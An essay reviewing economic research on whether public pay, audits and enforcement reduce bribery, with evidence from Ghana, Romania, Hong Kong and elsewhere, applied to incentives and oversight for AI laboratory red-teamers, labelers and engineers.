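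Landes and Posner replied that this would produce too much enforcement. Suppose an offence does $100 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in ten. A fine of $1,000 makes the expected penalty equal to the harm while keeping the cost of policing low. But private enforcers would be willing to spend up to $1,000 to catch each offender, ten times the harm done. The state could tax the enforcers to discourage this, but the tax would make bribery worthwhile again. If the tax is $400, the enforcer keeps $600 of the fine, so the enforcer and the offender both gain from any bribe between $600 and $1,000.

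Enforcers could also increase their income by inventing an offence, accusing an innocent person of a real one, tempting someone into an offence, or waiting for a planned crime to happen instead of preventing it. Landes and Posner thought that framing people would usually be a poor investment, because true accusations are easier to prove.

*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) shows that a reward large enough to stop bribery can also encourage officers to frame innocent people. In its main numerical example, the fine for an offence is $10,000. The authorities discover one bribe in ten and fine each party $10,000, so the expected fines for bribery total $2,000. Paying the officer $8,000 for reporting the offender is enough to end bribery. But the authorities expose only 6% of false accusations, so framing an innocent person becomes profitable once the reward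 exceeds $638. The best policy in this case is to pay $638 and tolerate bribes of about $7,500.

When enforcers have less bargaining power and fewer chances to frame people, the best reward is $9,600. Bribery stops, but enforcers extort nearly $9,400 at a time from innocent people by threatening to report them.

A laboratory that paid red-teamers for each flaw they found would face some of the same problems, though fabrication should be easier to control because a red-teamer can submit the exact prompts that produced a dangerous answer and a reviewer can run them again. If reviewers expose nine in ten false reports and each exposure costs the red-teamer $1,000 in lost work, fabrication pays only when the reward is above $9,000. Reviewers would find it harder to catch red-teamers who exaggerate how serious a flaw is.

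Competition also helps. Landes and Posner observed that an offender gains little by bribing one enforcer if another can still bring the case. Similarly, a criminal who pays one red-teamer to keep a flaw secret may waste the money if someone else soon finds it. But a flaw that only one person is likely to find could be worth far more to the criminal than any reward the laboratory offers.

Landes and Posner also warned that offenders might arrange to turn themselves in and collect the reward. Similarly, an engineer who trains a model could plant a flaw and split the payment with the red-teamer who reports it, which would give staff a financial reason to make the laboratory's models less safe.

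Payment per flaw also affects which tests people choose to run. Polinsky and Shavell compare enforcers who chase the same offenders to boats overfishing a shared stock, and note that people paid by result neglect shared work they get no credit for. Red-teamers would concentrate on the easiest flaws and have little reason to help a colleague or build a better test. Their income would also shrink as models became safer. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models a related problem in policing, where the authority cannot reduce crime below a certain level however much money it has for rewards.

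A red-teamer paid only for finding flaws would earn nothing for a month of testing that found none, although a laboratory needs reliable negative results before it releases a model. The laboratory could instead pay a salary for completing an agreed set of tests, whatever they find, and add a bonus for flaws that a reviewer can reproduce. The salary would give the red-teamer something to lose if caught taking a bribe, and the bonus would have to be low enough that planting flaws is not worth the risk.

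## Cross-country comparisons of public pay and corruption

Some governments pay their officials much better than others do, and some are much more corrupt, so economists have tested the theory by comparing countries. They usually run a regression, which estimates how a country's corruption score changes with its officials' pay while other measured characteristics stay the same:

corruption score = γ × relative wage + β × other characteristics + country effect + error.

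The corruption score usually comes from the opinions of experts or business people. The relative wage is average public pay divided by a comparison wage, usually the average in manufacturing. It is a proxy for the wage premium. If officials could earn the manufacturing wage elsewhere, a relative wage of 1.3 means a premium of 30% of that wage. The other characteristics include income per head and how democratic the country is. The country effect covers anything about a country that stays constant over the period, such as its legal tradition. If γ is negative, higher pay goes with less corruption.

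Researchers can estimate γ by comparing countries with one another or by following each country over time, and the two methods can give opposite answers. In the data used in *Do Higher Government Wages Reduce Corruption?* (Le, de Haan and Dietzenbacher, 2013), countries with higher relative wages tend to be more corrupt (the correlation is 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match). Yet when a single country raises its officials' relative pay, its corruption tends to fall. Poverty probably explains part of the difference. Poor countries are more corrupt on average, and public workers in the poorest countries earn more than twice as much as private ones, according to *Rewarding bureaucrats*, an article from the IGC, a research centre on economic growth.

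### The first estimate and the null results

In *Bureaucratic corruption and the rate of temptation*, Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2001) published what they believed was the first estimate of how civil service pay affects corruption. They found that better-paid civil services were less corrupt in a small sample of developing countries. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin, 2021) reports that, in the earlier study, paying officials twice the private-sector average was associated with a corruption score 0.5 points lower on a scale from 0 to 6.

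An effect of that size makes pay an expensive way to end corruption. Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2002), in a book chapter with the same title, estimate that it would take wages three to seven times those in manufacturing. Le and colleagues cite 19 times from the 2001 article. Both estimates are doubtful because they extrapolate far beyond what governments pay. In Le and colleagues' larger dataset, the average relative wage was 1.30 and the highest was 3.07.

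Not every study has found that better-paid officials are less corrupt. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries*, Rauch and Evans (1999) surveyed experts on 35 countries about the top 500 or so officials in each country's main economic agencies. The experts estimated how these officials' pay compared with that of private managers with similar training and responsibilities, and whether it had kept up with private pay over the previous twenty years. Countries with better-paid officials processed paperwork faster, but Rauch and Evans could not establish that they were less corrupt.

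Recruitment on merit mattered more than pay. Rauch and Evans measured it by the share of senior officials who had passed an examination or held a degree. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between countries, improved one of the two corruption ratings by about a third of a standard deviation.

These officials resemble senior laboratory staff more closely than anyone else in the cross-country research. But the highest option on the pay question was "higher" than private managers, so the survey can't distinguish a 10% premium from a 300% one, and the null result is weak evidence about very generous pay.

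Daniel Treisman, a political scientist, found no significant link between public pay and corruption in a small sample in 2000. *Reducing Bureaucratic Corruption*, a review of 260 studies by Gans-Morse, Borges and colleagues (2017), reports that Treisman later concluded from a more comprehensive analysis that the earlier correlations were not robust. Treisman also found no correlation between relative pay and how often citizens said they had encountered corruption. That result is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on experts' impressions.

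Ugo Panizza used household surveys from 13 Latin American countries. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues report that he likewise found no overall correlation between public pay and corruption, but Gans-Morse and colleagues count him among those who found a modest link. For less-educated workers, Panizza found that a larger public pay premium went with more corruption. One possible reason is that corrupt governments give well-paid jobs to their supporters, in which case the high pay would result from corruption rather than cause it.

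Cornell and Sundell (2020), in *Money matters*, suggest that some earlier researchers looked at the wrong people. Rauch and Evans asked about senior officials, but citizens pay most of their bribes to police officers, clerks and other ordinary employees. Using people's experiences of corruption and newer wage data from around the world, Cornell and Sundell found less corruption where public employees earned more relative to the country's average wage.

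They also tested whether corruption rises once pay no longer covers basic needs, since employees who can't live on their salaries may take bribes even if they have no wish to get rich. The evidence for this threshold was weaker than for relative pay. The distinction matters to an employer because, if only subsistence matters, a raise would reduce corruption among the worst-paid staff but not among those who can already cover their basic needs.

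### A larger effect in poor countries

Le and colleagues followed 76 countries between 1989 and 2010, with 898 observations. They took wages from household and labour surveys and corruption scores from the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG), a commercial rating for investors. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is the least corrupt and 6 the most. In their simplest model, raising officials' pay by an amount equal to the average manufacturing wage lowers the corruption score by 0.30.

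If factory workers in a country earn $10,000 a year, officials would earn $13,000 at the average ratio in the data. If the government raised officials' pay to $23,000, an increase of 77%, the model predicts that the country's corruption score would fall from the average of 2.69 to 2.39. At this rate, the government would have to pay officials about $103,000, more than ten times the factory wage, to bring the score to zero.

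This average conceals a large difference between poor and rich countries. When Le and colleagues let the effect vary with income, the predicted change in the score from one extra manufacturing wage became

−3.36 + 0.34 × ln(income per head),

where ln is the natural logarithm and income is in 2012 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. At $1,000 a head the score falls by about 1 point. At $8,842, roughly the income of Albania or Ecuador, it falls by 0.27. Above that level the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and beyond $19,468 it turns positive, though still not significantly so. Nothing abrupt happens at $8,842: the estimated effect shrinks steadily as income rises, and this is where the statistical evidence for it runs out.

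An and Kweon (2017), in *Do higher government wages induce less corruption?*, found a similar pattern using data from 1999 to 2008. Raising government pay by the equivalent of one manufacturing wage was associated with a fall of 0.26 units in perceived corruption, mainly in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, or where officials' relative pay was low. They calculated that governments outside the OECD would have to raise pay about sevenfold to match the OECD's level of corruption, though Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues cite the figure as tenfold.

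Theory did not clearly predict that pay would matter more in poor countries. Rich countries usually catch more corrupt officials, and a wage premium deters larger bribes when detection is likely. But a secure government job is harder to replace in a poor country, and many of the bribes there are small. Le and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a raise can persuade a clerk to forgo petty bribes, but that the remaining corruption in richer countries involves larger, more secret deals worth more than any salary a government could realistically pay.

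Comparisons among American states have not settled whether higher public pay reduces corruption in a rich country. Goel and Rich (1989) found fewer bribery convictions of civil servants where the public pay premium was larger, but Alt and Lassen (2014) found no correlation between relative pay and corruption convictions. Both studies rely on convictions, which also depend on how hard prosecutors look for corruption.

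### Unequal pay within the public sector

Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues asked whether the effect of public pay on corruption depends on how evenly a government distributes that pay. They compared the pay of public employees with that of private employees of the same age, sex, education and location, and measured inequality as the ratio of the 90th percentile public wage to the 10th. This ratio ranged from about 2.4 in Slovakia to 10.3 in Russia. In their 2021 paper, they found that public pay had no significant effect on corruption on average. Higher pay reduced corruption where public wages were fairly equal and could increase it where they were very unequal.

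The estimates in the revised version, by Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin (2023), cover 36 countries and 454 observations. They imply that raising the public pay premium by ten percentage points changes corruption by

−0.217 + 0.0396 × (90/10 ratio)

standard deviations. One standard deviation is about 0.9 points on the World Bank's corruption index, on which the countries in the sample span 3.7 points. At Slovakia's ratio, corruption falls by 0.12 standard deviations. At the average ratio of 4.8 it falls by only 0.03, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect disappears at a ratio of about 5.5, and at Russia's ratio corruption rises by 0.19.

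They offer three explanations. An equal percentage raise gives far more money to top officials, who might use it to join clubs and attend parties where they can meet potential bribers. Large bonuses also give a lazy worker more reason to bribe the supervisor who could take the bonus away. Finally, auditors may look harder at highly paid officials, in which case corruption would seem to rise only because auditors were exposing more of it.

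The result is less solid than the formula makes it look. Without the inequality term, the same data show a small but statistically significant fall in corruption when pay rises, so the finding of no average effect depends on including that term. On the World Bank index, the pattern is not statistically significant when the comparison group includes informal private workers. It also disappears when each country's data are averaged over the whole period.

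In one simulation, which scores corruption from 0 to 1, doubling public wages lowers Albania's corruption from 0.74 to 0.52, about the level of Italy, but raises Brazil's from 0.65 to 0.88. Doubling wages goes well beyond the model's data, in which the largest public pay premium was 51%.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the corruption scores. The three best-known indices give closely matching pictures of which countries are corrupt, but differ much more on whether a particular country is getting better or worse. Le and colleagues found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.37 between the indices' changes from 1996 to 2010. A study that follows each country over time relies entirely on those changes.

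Researchers disagree about which corruption index to trust, and the two most detailed studies of changes within countries used different ones. Le and colleagues chose the ICRG because its compilers use a consistent method, whereas the World Bank and Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, change the surveys behind their indices from year to year. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues used those two indices and avoided the ICRG because two other researchers had advised against using it to track countries over time.

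The wage figures also have problems. Many early researchers estimated public pay by dividing a government's total wage bill by its number of employees, but countries count part-time and temporary staff differently. Public employees also tend to differ from factory workers in age and education, so a high relative wage may only mean that the government employs more graduates. IGC reports that after adjusting for these differences, the public pay premium disappears in rich countries but partly remains in the poorest ones.

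Corruption may also cause low pay. A corrupt government collects less tax and may be unable to afford good salaries, or it may decide that officials already earn enough from bribes, as Van Rijckeghem and Weder warned about their own results in 1997. A government that deliberately pays a capitulation wage would produce the same pattern. Le and colleagues tried to rule out reverse causation by using pay from one, two and three years earlier, and still found the link. But a government that expects to stay corrupt can hold down pay years in advance, and Le and colleagues concede that the test is imperfect.

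In 2021, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues also used the share of private employees with a contract to predict changes in public pay that came from the private job market. This method works only if contracts affect corruption solely through public pay. They left the results out of the 2023 version, acknowledging that critics could question the method.

Differences in enforcement may matter most. In the no-bribe condition, the effect of pay depends on the chance of detection, so the same raise could deter large bribes in one country and almost no bribes in another. A single γ averages these effects. A government that raises salaries may also start auditing its officials at the same time, and the estimated effect of salaries could then include the effect of the audits. In their review, Gans-Morse and colleagues concluded that adequate pay seems necessary but not sufficient for controlling corruption,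 and that the most robust evidence supports monitoring, such as audits.

### From civil servants to AI oversight staff

None of these regressions includes AI companies, so applying their results to oversight staff is an inference. The income result seems more relevant to labelers than to rich engineers. A labeler in Kenya who makes a few dollars a day resembles the badly paid clerk in Le and colleagues' explanation, in that the likely bribes are small and a modest raise could compete with them. If Cornell and Sundell are right about subsistence, the first few extra dollars may also reduce corruption the most.

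This evidence is harder to apply to American labelers. Many of them are badly paid, but they live in a country far above the income at which Le and colleagues could detect an effect. Higher pay might still work for them if it works in poor countries because bribes are small and good jobs are scarce, but it might not if the reason is something else about those countries. Panizza's result for less-educated workers is another reason for caution.

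Labelers also lack the job security that makes a government post worth protecting. Le and colleagues included a four-point measure of bureaucratic quality, which reflects fair recruitment and career prospects. In their full model, a one-point improvement lowered the corruption score by 0.42, more than the average effect of an extra manufacturing wage. For a contractor whose project may end this week, a longer contract might therefore discourage corruption more than a higher hourly rate would.

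The regressions give little reason to expect that another raise would do much to prevent bribery among engineers and evaluators at the laboratories. The bribes that matter most there, such as payment for model weights, are large and secret, like the corruption that Le and colleagues think salaries cannot prevent in rich countries. Gans-Morse and colleagues also point to repeated corruption scandals among well-paid European Union officials. But no government in the data pays its average official close to a laboratory salary, so the regressions cannot rule out an effect at that level.

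The inequality result may also matter for companies that depend on both laboratory employees and data workers. The average Anthropic employee costs about 57 times the median American data worker's pay, while the 90/10 ratio in Russia's public sector was 10.3. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and labelers usually work for a separate contractor. Still, a 10% raise for everyone would give the average laboratory employee about $128,000 more a year and the median data worker about $2,300 more. If equal percentage raises do increase corruption where pay is very unequal, such a raise would be a poor use of the money.

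Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found no significant link between inequality by itself and corruption, only that inequality affected how well raises worked against corruption. Their results therefore don't imply that cutting engineers' pay would make labelers more honest. A company worried about labelers could raise their pay alone, which would narrow the gap.

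## Pay changes within countries, under weak and strong monitoring

Pay changes within a single country are more informative than comparisons between countries, whose governments differ widely in enforcement. If a government raises pay for police officers but not customs officers, researchers can measure the change in bribery in each group and subtract one from the other. This removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally, such as inflation or an election.

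Economists have studied pay changes under very different levels of enforcement. Police officers at roadside checkpoints in Ghana risked little by taking bribes, while civil servants in Hong Kong risked prison.

### Police pay in Ghana

On 1 July 2010, Ghana's government doubled the salaries of the police, historically its worst-paid employees. One aim was to stop officers from demanding money from drivers. Customs officers, who run checkpoints on the same roads, got no such raise.

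In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang measured the effect with records from long-haul truck drivers. Between 2006 and 2012, an American aid project asked drivers travelling between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, to record how long each stop took and what they paid. The data cover 2,147 trucks and 47,383 stops, about 35,000 of them in Ghana. Only drivers whose papers were in order took part, so officers had no legal reason to charge them. The average payment in Ghana was just under $1.

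After the raise, police officers spent about 1.6 minutes (19%) longer on each stop, relative to customs officers. They also took about 25% (roughly $0.25) more money per stop. They let 19% of trucks go without paying, up from 10%, but stopped trucks 8% more often. Drivers therefore paid about as many bribes per trip as before, but the bribes were larger.

Two trends make the increase in bribes less certain. Police bribes had been growing faster than customs bribes since 2008, before the raise. Customs officers also took smaller bribes after July 2010, which would widen the gap even if the police had changed nothing. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang found an even larger increase, 34%, when they used stops in Burkina Faso, where police pay stayed the same, as the comparison. They found no effect when they pretended that the raise had happened a year earlier. They also point out that doubling police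 pay did not stop the growth in bribes, even if that growth only continued an old trend.

The no-bribe condition can explain why the raise failed to reduce bribery, since the government did not step up enforcement at the same time, but not why bribes would grow. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang suggest that the raise changed how much income officers thought they should have. They got the idea from a taxi driver in Accra, who told them that the raise had made policemen "more important" people, and that important people need high incomes. Relatives may also have started asking the better-paid officers for more money, though the researchers could not test this directly.

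The result counts against the fair-wage hypothesis, which predicts that a large raise for badly paid staff would reduce bribery even without monitoring. The hypothesis can fit this result only if the officers' idea of fair pay rose along with their salaries.

### A pay cut in Romania

Romania provides the opposite test. On 7 May 2010, its president unexpectedly announced a 25% pay cut for all public employees, to start on 1 July. Between those dates, about 200,000 students sat the baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam that largely decides who gets into university. The cut would apply to teachers and principals in public schools but not to those in private schools.

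Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2014), in *The Impact of an Unexpected Wage Cut on Corruption*, compared public and private schools' results between 2007 and 2010 on a written Romanian-language test that every student takes. In 2010, average marks in public schools rose by 0.27 points on a ten-point scale relative to private schools, and the pass rate rose by 3.3 percentage points. Students had only three weeks of school left after the pay cut was announced, so they had little time to learn more.

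Borcan and colleagues attribute the rise to bribery. Students could buy a pass in one test for about €350, or in the whole exam for €500. Staff arranged for someone to mark the paper generously, or replaced it with a photocopy of the correct answers. About 150 people were prosecuted over the 2010 exam, compared with essentially none in earlier years, although prosecutors may also have looked harder that year.

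Nobody observed the bribes directly, so the case for bribery depends on ruling out other explanations. The rise in marks came almost entirely from counties where residents reported more bribery in schools, and examiners did not expel more public-school students for ordinary cheating. But private schools made up only about 6% of the sample and tended to have weaker students. When Borcan and colleagues allowed public and private schools to follow different trends before 2010, the estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant.

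Monitoring at these exams was weak but not absent. Most of the cases were discovered because someone involved in the deal, usually a student, reported it. Pay seems to have mattered here, whereas in Ghana a far larger change in pay did not reduce bribery. This may be because people react more strongly to losing money than to gaining it. The staff had not yet received their reduced pay at the time of the exam, so resentment or worry about the coming months probably influenced them more than immediate hardship.

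In 2011, the authorities put video cameras in the exam rooms and threatened staff with dismissal. The overall pass rate dropped from its usual level of around 80% to 44%. The drop was more than ten times the rise that Borcan and colleagues attribute to the pay cut, and salaries were still below their old level. The comparison is rough, because cameras also stop students from copying each other and because every school got them at once, which leaves no comparison group. Even so, the government seems to have stopped much of the cheating by watching teachers when it could not afford to restore their pay.

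### Salary thresholds for European mayors

Many European countries set mayors' salaries by town population. Researchers can estimate the effect of pay by comparing towns just above a salary threshold, such as 5,000 residents, with very similar towns just below it. European mayors answer to auditors, courts and voters, so they presumably face more monitoring than Ghanaian police officers do, though these studies didn't measure the mayors' chance of being caught.

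*Revisiting the Link between Politicians' Salaries and Corruption* (Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani, 2026) matches 97 such thresholds in eleven EU countries to 2.4 million public contracts from 2006 to 2020. At the average threshold, a mayor's pay rises by about 15%, from €2,650 to €3,050 a month after adjusting for price differences.

The researchers did not observe bribes. They gave each contract a risk score between 0 and 1, based on six warning signs:

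- the town did not hold an open competition
- it did not publish a call for bids
- it gave companies very little time to bid
- it chose the winner unusually fast
- only one company made a bid
- the town spent much of its money with a few suppliers.

Any one of these can have an innocent cause, but earlier research found that high scores are correlated with overpriced contracts and with people's own reports of corruption.

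Risk was lower where mayors earned more, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which thresholds the researchers include.

| Thresholds included | Number | Fall in risk score | Fall in per cent | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only politicians' pay changes | 25, in six countries | 0.078 | 67% | 0.12 |
| At most two other rules change | 53, in ten countries | 0.051 | about 20% | about 0.26 |
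| All thresholds | 97, in eleven countries | 0.02 | about 5% | about 0.40 |

The starting scores in the last two rows, which follow from the other figures, explain much of the spread in the percentages. The largest fall in the score is about four times the smallest, but the percentages differ by a factor of 13 because the 25 cleanest thresholds also have a much lower starting score. The 67% depends on how that starting score is estimated. In simple averages around the same 25 thresholds, the score drops from 0.3 to 0.18, a fall of 40%.

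The rest of the spread probably comes from other rules that change at the same thresholds. At most thresholds, a town that grows past the limit also gets a larger council, more money from the central government, or some other change. Extra money may create more chances for corruption and so hide part of the benefit of higher pay. The 25 thresholds where only pay changes avoid this problem, so they give the best evidence about pay itself. But that estimate comes from 165 municipalities, about 1% of those in the data, which makes it the weakest evidence about Europe as a whole.

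In 2018, Romania introduced six new salary thresholds and abolished four old ones, which allowed a further check. Towns on either side of the new thresholds had similar risk scores before the reform, but afterwards scores were 0.18 lower on the better-paid side. Klasnja and colleagues also found larger effects where the pay rise was larger. Unmeasured differences between towns could produce both results only if they closely followed the salary rules.

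These raises are far smaller than the threefold to nineteenfold increases that some cross-country estimates implied. This is partly because the cross-country figures describe what it would take to end corruption, while a 15% raise only lowers the risk. But Klasnja and colleagues conclude that economists may have exaggerated how much governments need to pay to get any benefit. For the median American data worker, a 15% raise would cost about $3,400 a year.

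### Better pay and criminal attacks in Italy

In Italy, Pulejo and Querubín studied the threshold at 5,000 residents in more detail. Above it, a mayor earns €2,511 a month, €558 more than in a slightly smaller town. Pay for members of the mayor's cabinet more than triples, from about €391 to €1,256 a month.

Better-paid administrations handled public works contracts more cleanly. Councils above the pay threshold were less likely to keep a contract's value just below the legal limit at which stricter checks and competition rules apply. They also invited about 25% more companies to bid, and the winners subcontracted less of the work. Subcontracting is a common way of passing money to firms with criminal links.

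Criminals responded with threats and violence. Pulejo and Querubín used records of 3,051 attacks on public officials, which the anti-corruption group Avviso Pubblico collected between 2014 and 2020. They found that better-paid administrations were seven percentage points more likely to suffer at least one attack, from a starting rate of roughly 5%. In one case, someone set fire to the car of an official responsible for public works. Ordinary councillors, who get no raise at the threshold, did not suffer more attacks, which makes it less likely that the increase occurred just because larger towns are more dangerous.

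Other rules also change at 5,000 residents, including one that gives larger towns more experienced auditors. Pulejo and Querubín show that attacks were already more common before these auditors arrived, so the auditors did not cause the attacks. The auditors could still have helped clean up the contracts, in which case the benefit would come from pay and monitoring together.

The two research teams disagree about why higher pay works. Both compared mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors who had reached their term limit, and both found that pay had a similar effect in the two groups. Klasnja and colleagues infer that higher salaries mainly attract more honest candidates. Pulejo and Querubín infer only that re-election is not the motive. They also followed the same mayors before and after the 2011 census raised their pay. These mayors' contracting improved only after the raise,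 so recruitment cannot be the whole explanation. The term-limit comparison can't show which explanation is right, because a mayor with a term limit might behave better out of honesty or because they need the money less.

The improvement may not last, however. In the published version of the study, Pulejo and Querubín report that the effects of pay fade after three years. Mayors may get used to the money, or they may have less future pay to lose as a five-year term runs out.

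The Italian results also suggest which bribes a moderate raise can compete with. Bribes in proven procurement cases were typically €2,000 to €3,000, about one month's salary for a mayor of a town this size, though some were as low as €50.

### Hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires

All the studies above compare people with different pay under roughly the same monitoring. In Buenos Aires, the monitoring changed when the city began a crackdown on corruption in its public hospitals in 1996. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tracked what the hospitals paid for basic supplies. They chose products that differ little in quality, so a high price suggests that the buyer was either careless or receiving a kickback.

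Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months. They rose again as the crackdown eased, but stayed 10% below their old level. Some hospitals paid their purchasing staff better than others, so Di Tella and Schargrodsky could also test whether higher wages went with lower prices in each period.

| Period | Auditing | Did better-paid staff get lower prices? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | Almost none | No |
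| First nine months | Most intense | No |
| Later months | Intermediate | Yes |

The no-bribe condition predicts this pattern. Pay has no effect without audits, and under very intense audits even a badly paid buyer refuses most kickbacks, so raising the wage prevents few more. Higher pay makes a difference under moderate audits, where a kickback is tempting to a buyer on a low wage but too risky for one on a high wage.

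Di Tella and Schargrodsky had only 544 observations and inferred the intensity of auditing from the stage of the crackdown. Bris and colleagues object that prices are an indirect measure of corruption, because staff who never took bribes may still follow rules more carefully when they know someone is watching. That could explain why prices fell during the crackdown, but it less easily explains why wages mattered only in the later months. If better-paid buyers were simply better negotiators, they should have got lower prices all along.

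U4's *Pay for honesty*, a policy brief on Latin American hospitals, concludes that raises are likely to fail where officials generally go unpunished. It recommends combining raises with basic audits and prosecution.

### Departments in Hong Kong

Hong Kong once had the same problem as Ghana. In 1868, its governor opposed raising police pay because he thought it would lead only to the "acceptance of bribes in addition to increased salaries". By the early 1970s, corruption was open and organised. After a senior police commander under investigation fled to London, the government created the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) in 1974.

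The new agency answered directly to the governor and could investigate any department. Prosecutors could convict a civil servant for having more wealth than an official salary could explain, and the defendant had to prove that the money was legitimate. Courts normally sent corrupt officials to prison and confiscated the bribes. In ICAC's surveys, the share of people who said they would report corruption rose from around 30% in 1988 to over 80% in 2020.

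Bris and colleagues compared 90 government departments from 1974 to 2019, using data on 41,540 complaints, 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions. Because every department faced the same anti-corruption agency, ICAC, and the same courts, differences in enforcement between places cannot explain the results. The researchers adjusted for differences in departments' opportunities for bribery using the number of times ICAC had reviewed each department's procedures.

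The study compared each year's cases with salaries from around three years earlier, because a typical case reached court about three years after the corruption began. A 10% rise in a department's average pay went with 2% fewer prosecutions and 10% to 18% fewer convictions. It also went with a 4% to 5% fall in the total amount of bribes, based on press releases that often gave the size and date of a bribe.

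The figure for convictions is less reliable than it looks. The police account for 45% of all convictions, and each of the other departments has roughly one every five years, so a very large percentage change can occur by chance. The smaller effects on prosecutions and bribes are probably a better guide to the effect of a raise.

These pay changes were not a natural experiment either. Bris and colleagues calculated average pay by dividing a department's pay bill by its number of staff, so a department that replaced junior clerks with senior specialists would appear to have raised salaries. The specialists might also have had fewer opportunities to take bribes. The researchers adjusted for the number of staff, but that does not account for changes in the kind of staff.

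Hong Kong sets civil service pay with the help of annual surveys of private salaries, so a general raise mostly keeps up with outside wages rather than increasing the premium over them. Raises may still have deterred bribery because a convicted official went to prison and lost the whole salary, not just the premium.

### When people doubted future enforcement

The link between higher pay and lower corruption in Hong Kong stopped holding around 1997, when Britain returned the territory to China. Bris and colleagues repeated their analysis for every 15-year period in the data. In many of the periods between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, higher pay went with more corruption. Across all periods, significant negative links still outnumbered positive ones, by more than two to one for convictions and more than six to one for prosecutions.

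Enforcement did not weaken in those years. The number of ICAC investigators per 1,000 civil servants rose from about four in 1993 to six in 2002, and the anti-corruption laws stayed the same. But people expected it to weaken. The share of the public who thought ICAC was effective fell by almost 20 percentage points between 1993 and 2000, then recovered to 87% by 2010.

Bris and colleagues conclude that pay deters bribery only while officials believe they may be punished. They considered whether pay freezes in the 2000s explained the result instead, but the normal pattern had returned in the periods when the freezes should have had an effect.

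The explanation fits the theory, but the evidence for it is thin. Neighbouring 15-year periods share most of their data, so many abnormal results may reflect a single unusual episode. Many people also feared that some officials would take what money they could and move abroad before the handover. An official who plans to emigrate next year has little future salary to lose, even if enforcement remains strict. Doubts about enforcement and short expected careers would both have weakened the effect of pay, and their effects cannot be separated in the data.

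### Audits with pay unchanged

Benjamin Olken tested monitoring without changing anyone's pay in an experiment described in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). It covered more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for officials in randomly chosen villages to learn in advance that auditors would certainly come.

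After the villages finished their roads, engineers dug samples from them and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. The gap between this estimate and what officials claimed to have spent was the measure of missing money. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28%. Encouraging villagers to attend meetings and hold officials to account had little effect on average.

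Olken assigned the audits at random, so this is stronger evidence than any of the pay studies. Even when everyone knew an audit was coming, more than two-thirds of the money that would otherwise have gone missing still did. An auditor who examines the receipts may not notice that the layer of gravel is too thin, so a 100% chance of an audit may mean a much smaller chance of detection. Even detection may not be enough. Lagunes (2017) emphasises that gathering information about officials works only if the guilty risk punishment.

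People also adapt to audits. Officials in the audited Indonesian villages gave more of the project jobs to relatives, which auditors were less likely to treat as theft. In *Playing Whac-A-Mole in the Fight against Corruption*, Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2021) raise a similar concern about Brazil, where officials may switch to forms of corruption that audits do not cover.

Audits can discourage good practice. *Distortion by Audit* reports that auditors in Chile made more than twice as many checks on an auctioned public contract as on a similar one awarded directly, because auctions have more steps and so more places to make a mistake. After audits, officials held fewer auctions, and suppliers faced less competition. An AI laboratory could create the same problem if it checked every step of a complicated safety test but hardly looked at a simple one, because evaluators would have a reason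 to choose simple tests.

### Whether pay and monitoring strengthen or replace each other

Pay and monitoring are complements if more of one makes the other work better, and substitutes if more of one makes the other less necessary. Buenos Aires provides the most direct evidence, because the same hospitals went through different levels of auditing within two years. Pay and auditing were complements there as auditing rose from almost nothing to a moderate level, but substitutes once auditing became very intense.

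Ghana fits the lower end of this pattern, since doubling police pay without better enforcement did not reduce bribes. Hong Kong may belong in the middle rather than at the upper end, even though its anti-corruption regime was one of the strictest anywhere. Its penalties were very heavy, but the chance of detection may have been only moderate. ICAC relied heavily on complaints and received about 19 for every prosecution. Many were probably unfounded, but many guilty officials probably also escaped. A heavy penalty with a moderate chance of detection would give officials a good reason to protect a high salary, which may explain why pay still mattered in Hong Kong.

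Romania's exam results are harder to reconcile with the pattern, because a pay cut seems to have increased bribery even though monitoring was weak. The evidence on European mayors is also ambiguous. Klasnja and colleagues found that pay had the largest effects in the more corrupt regions of the EU, where monitoring is presumably worse. This could mean that pay makes up for missing monitoring, or only that less corrupt regions have little corruption left to reduce. They also tested whether pay matters less for directly elected mayors, who face closer scrutiny than those chosen by a local assembly, and found mixed results.

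Pay probably helps most when staff see a substantial but far from certain risk of losing their job for taking a bribe. None of these studies measured the probability of detection, so we can't tell whether that middle range begins at 10% or at 40%. Comparisons between the countries are also rough, because the jobs, bribes and measures of corruption differ.

For an employer with almost no monitoring, the evidence favours spending on monitoring first. A company that never checks its labelers' work resembles the Ghanaian government in 2010, and would probably gain more from starting to check than from doubling everyone's pay. A modest raise becomes more useful once labelers know they might be caught. The same order would apply to evaluators, although whether a laboratory has already reached the middle range of monitoring depends on its safeguards.

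Cutting pay may be riskier than failing to raise it. If Romanian teachers reacted to the announcement of a pay cut before they lost any money, a contractor that tells its labelers their rates will fall next month should increase its checks immediately. A laboratory that wants high salaries to deter bribery must also convince its staff that it will act on any bribery it finds. Hong Kong's experience suggests that doubt about this can weaken the effect of pay even when investigators work as hard as before.

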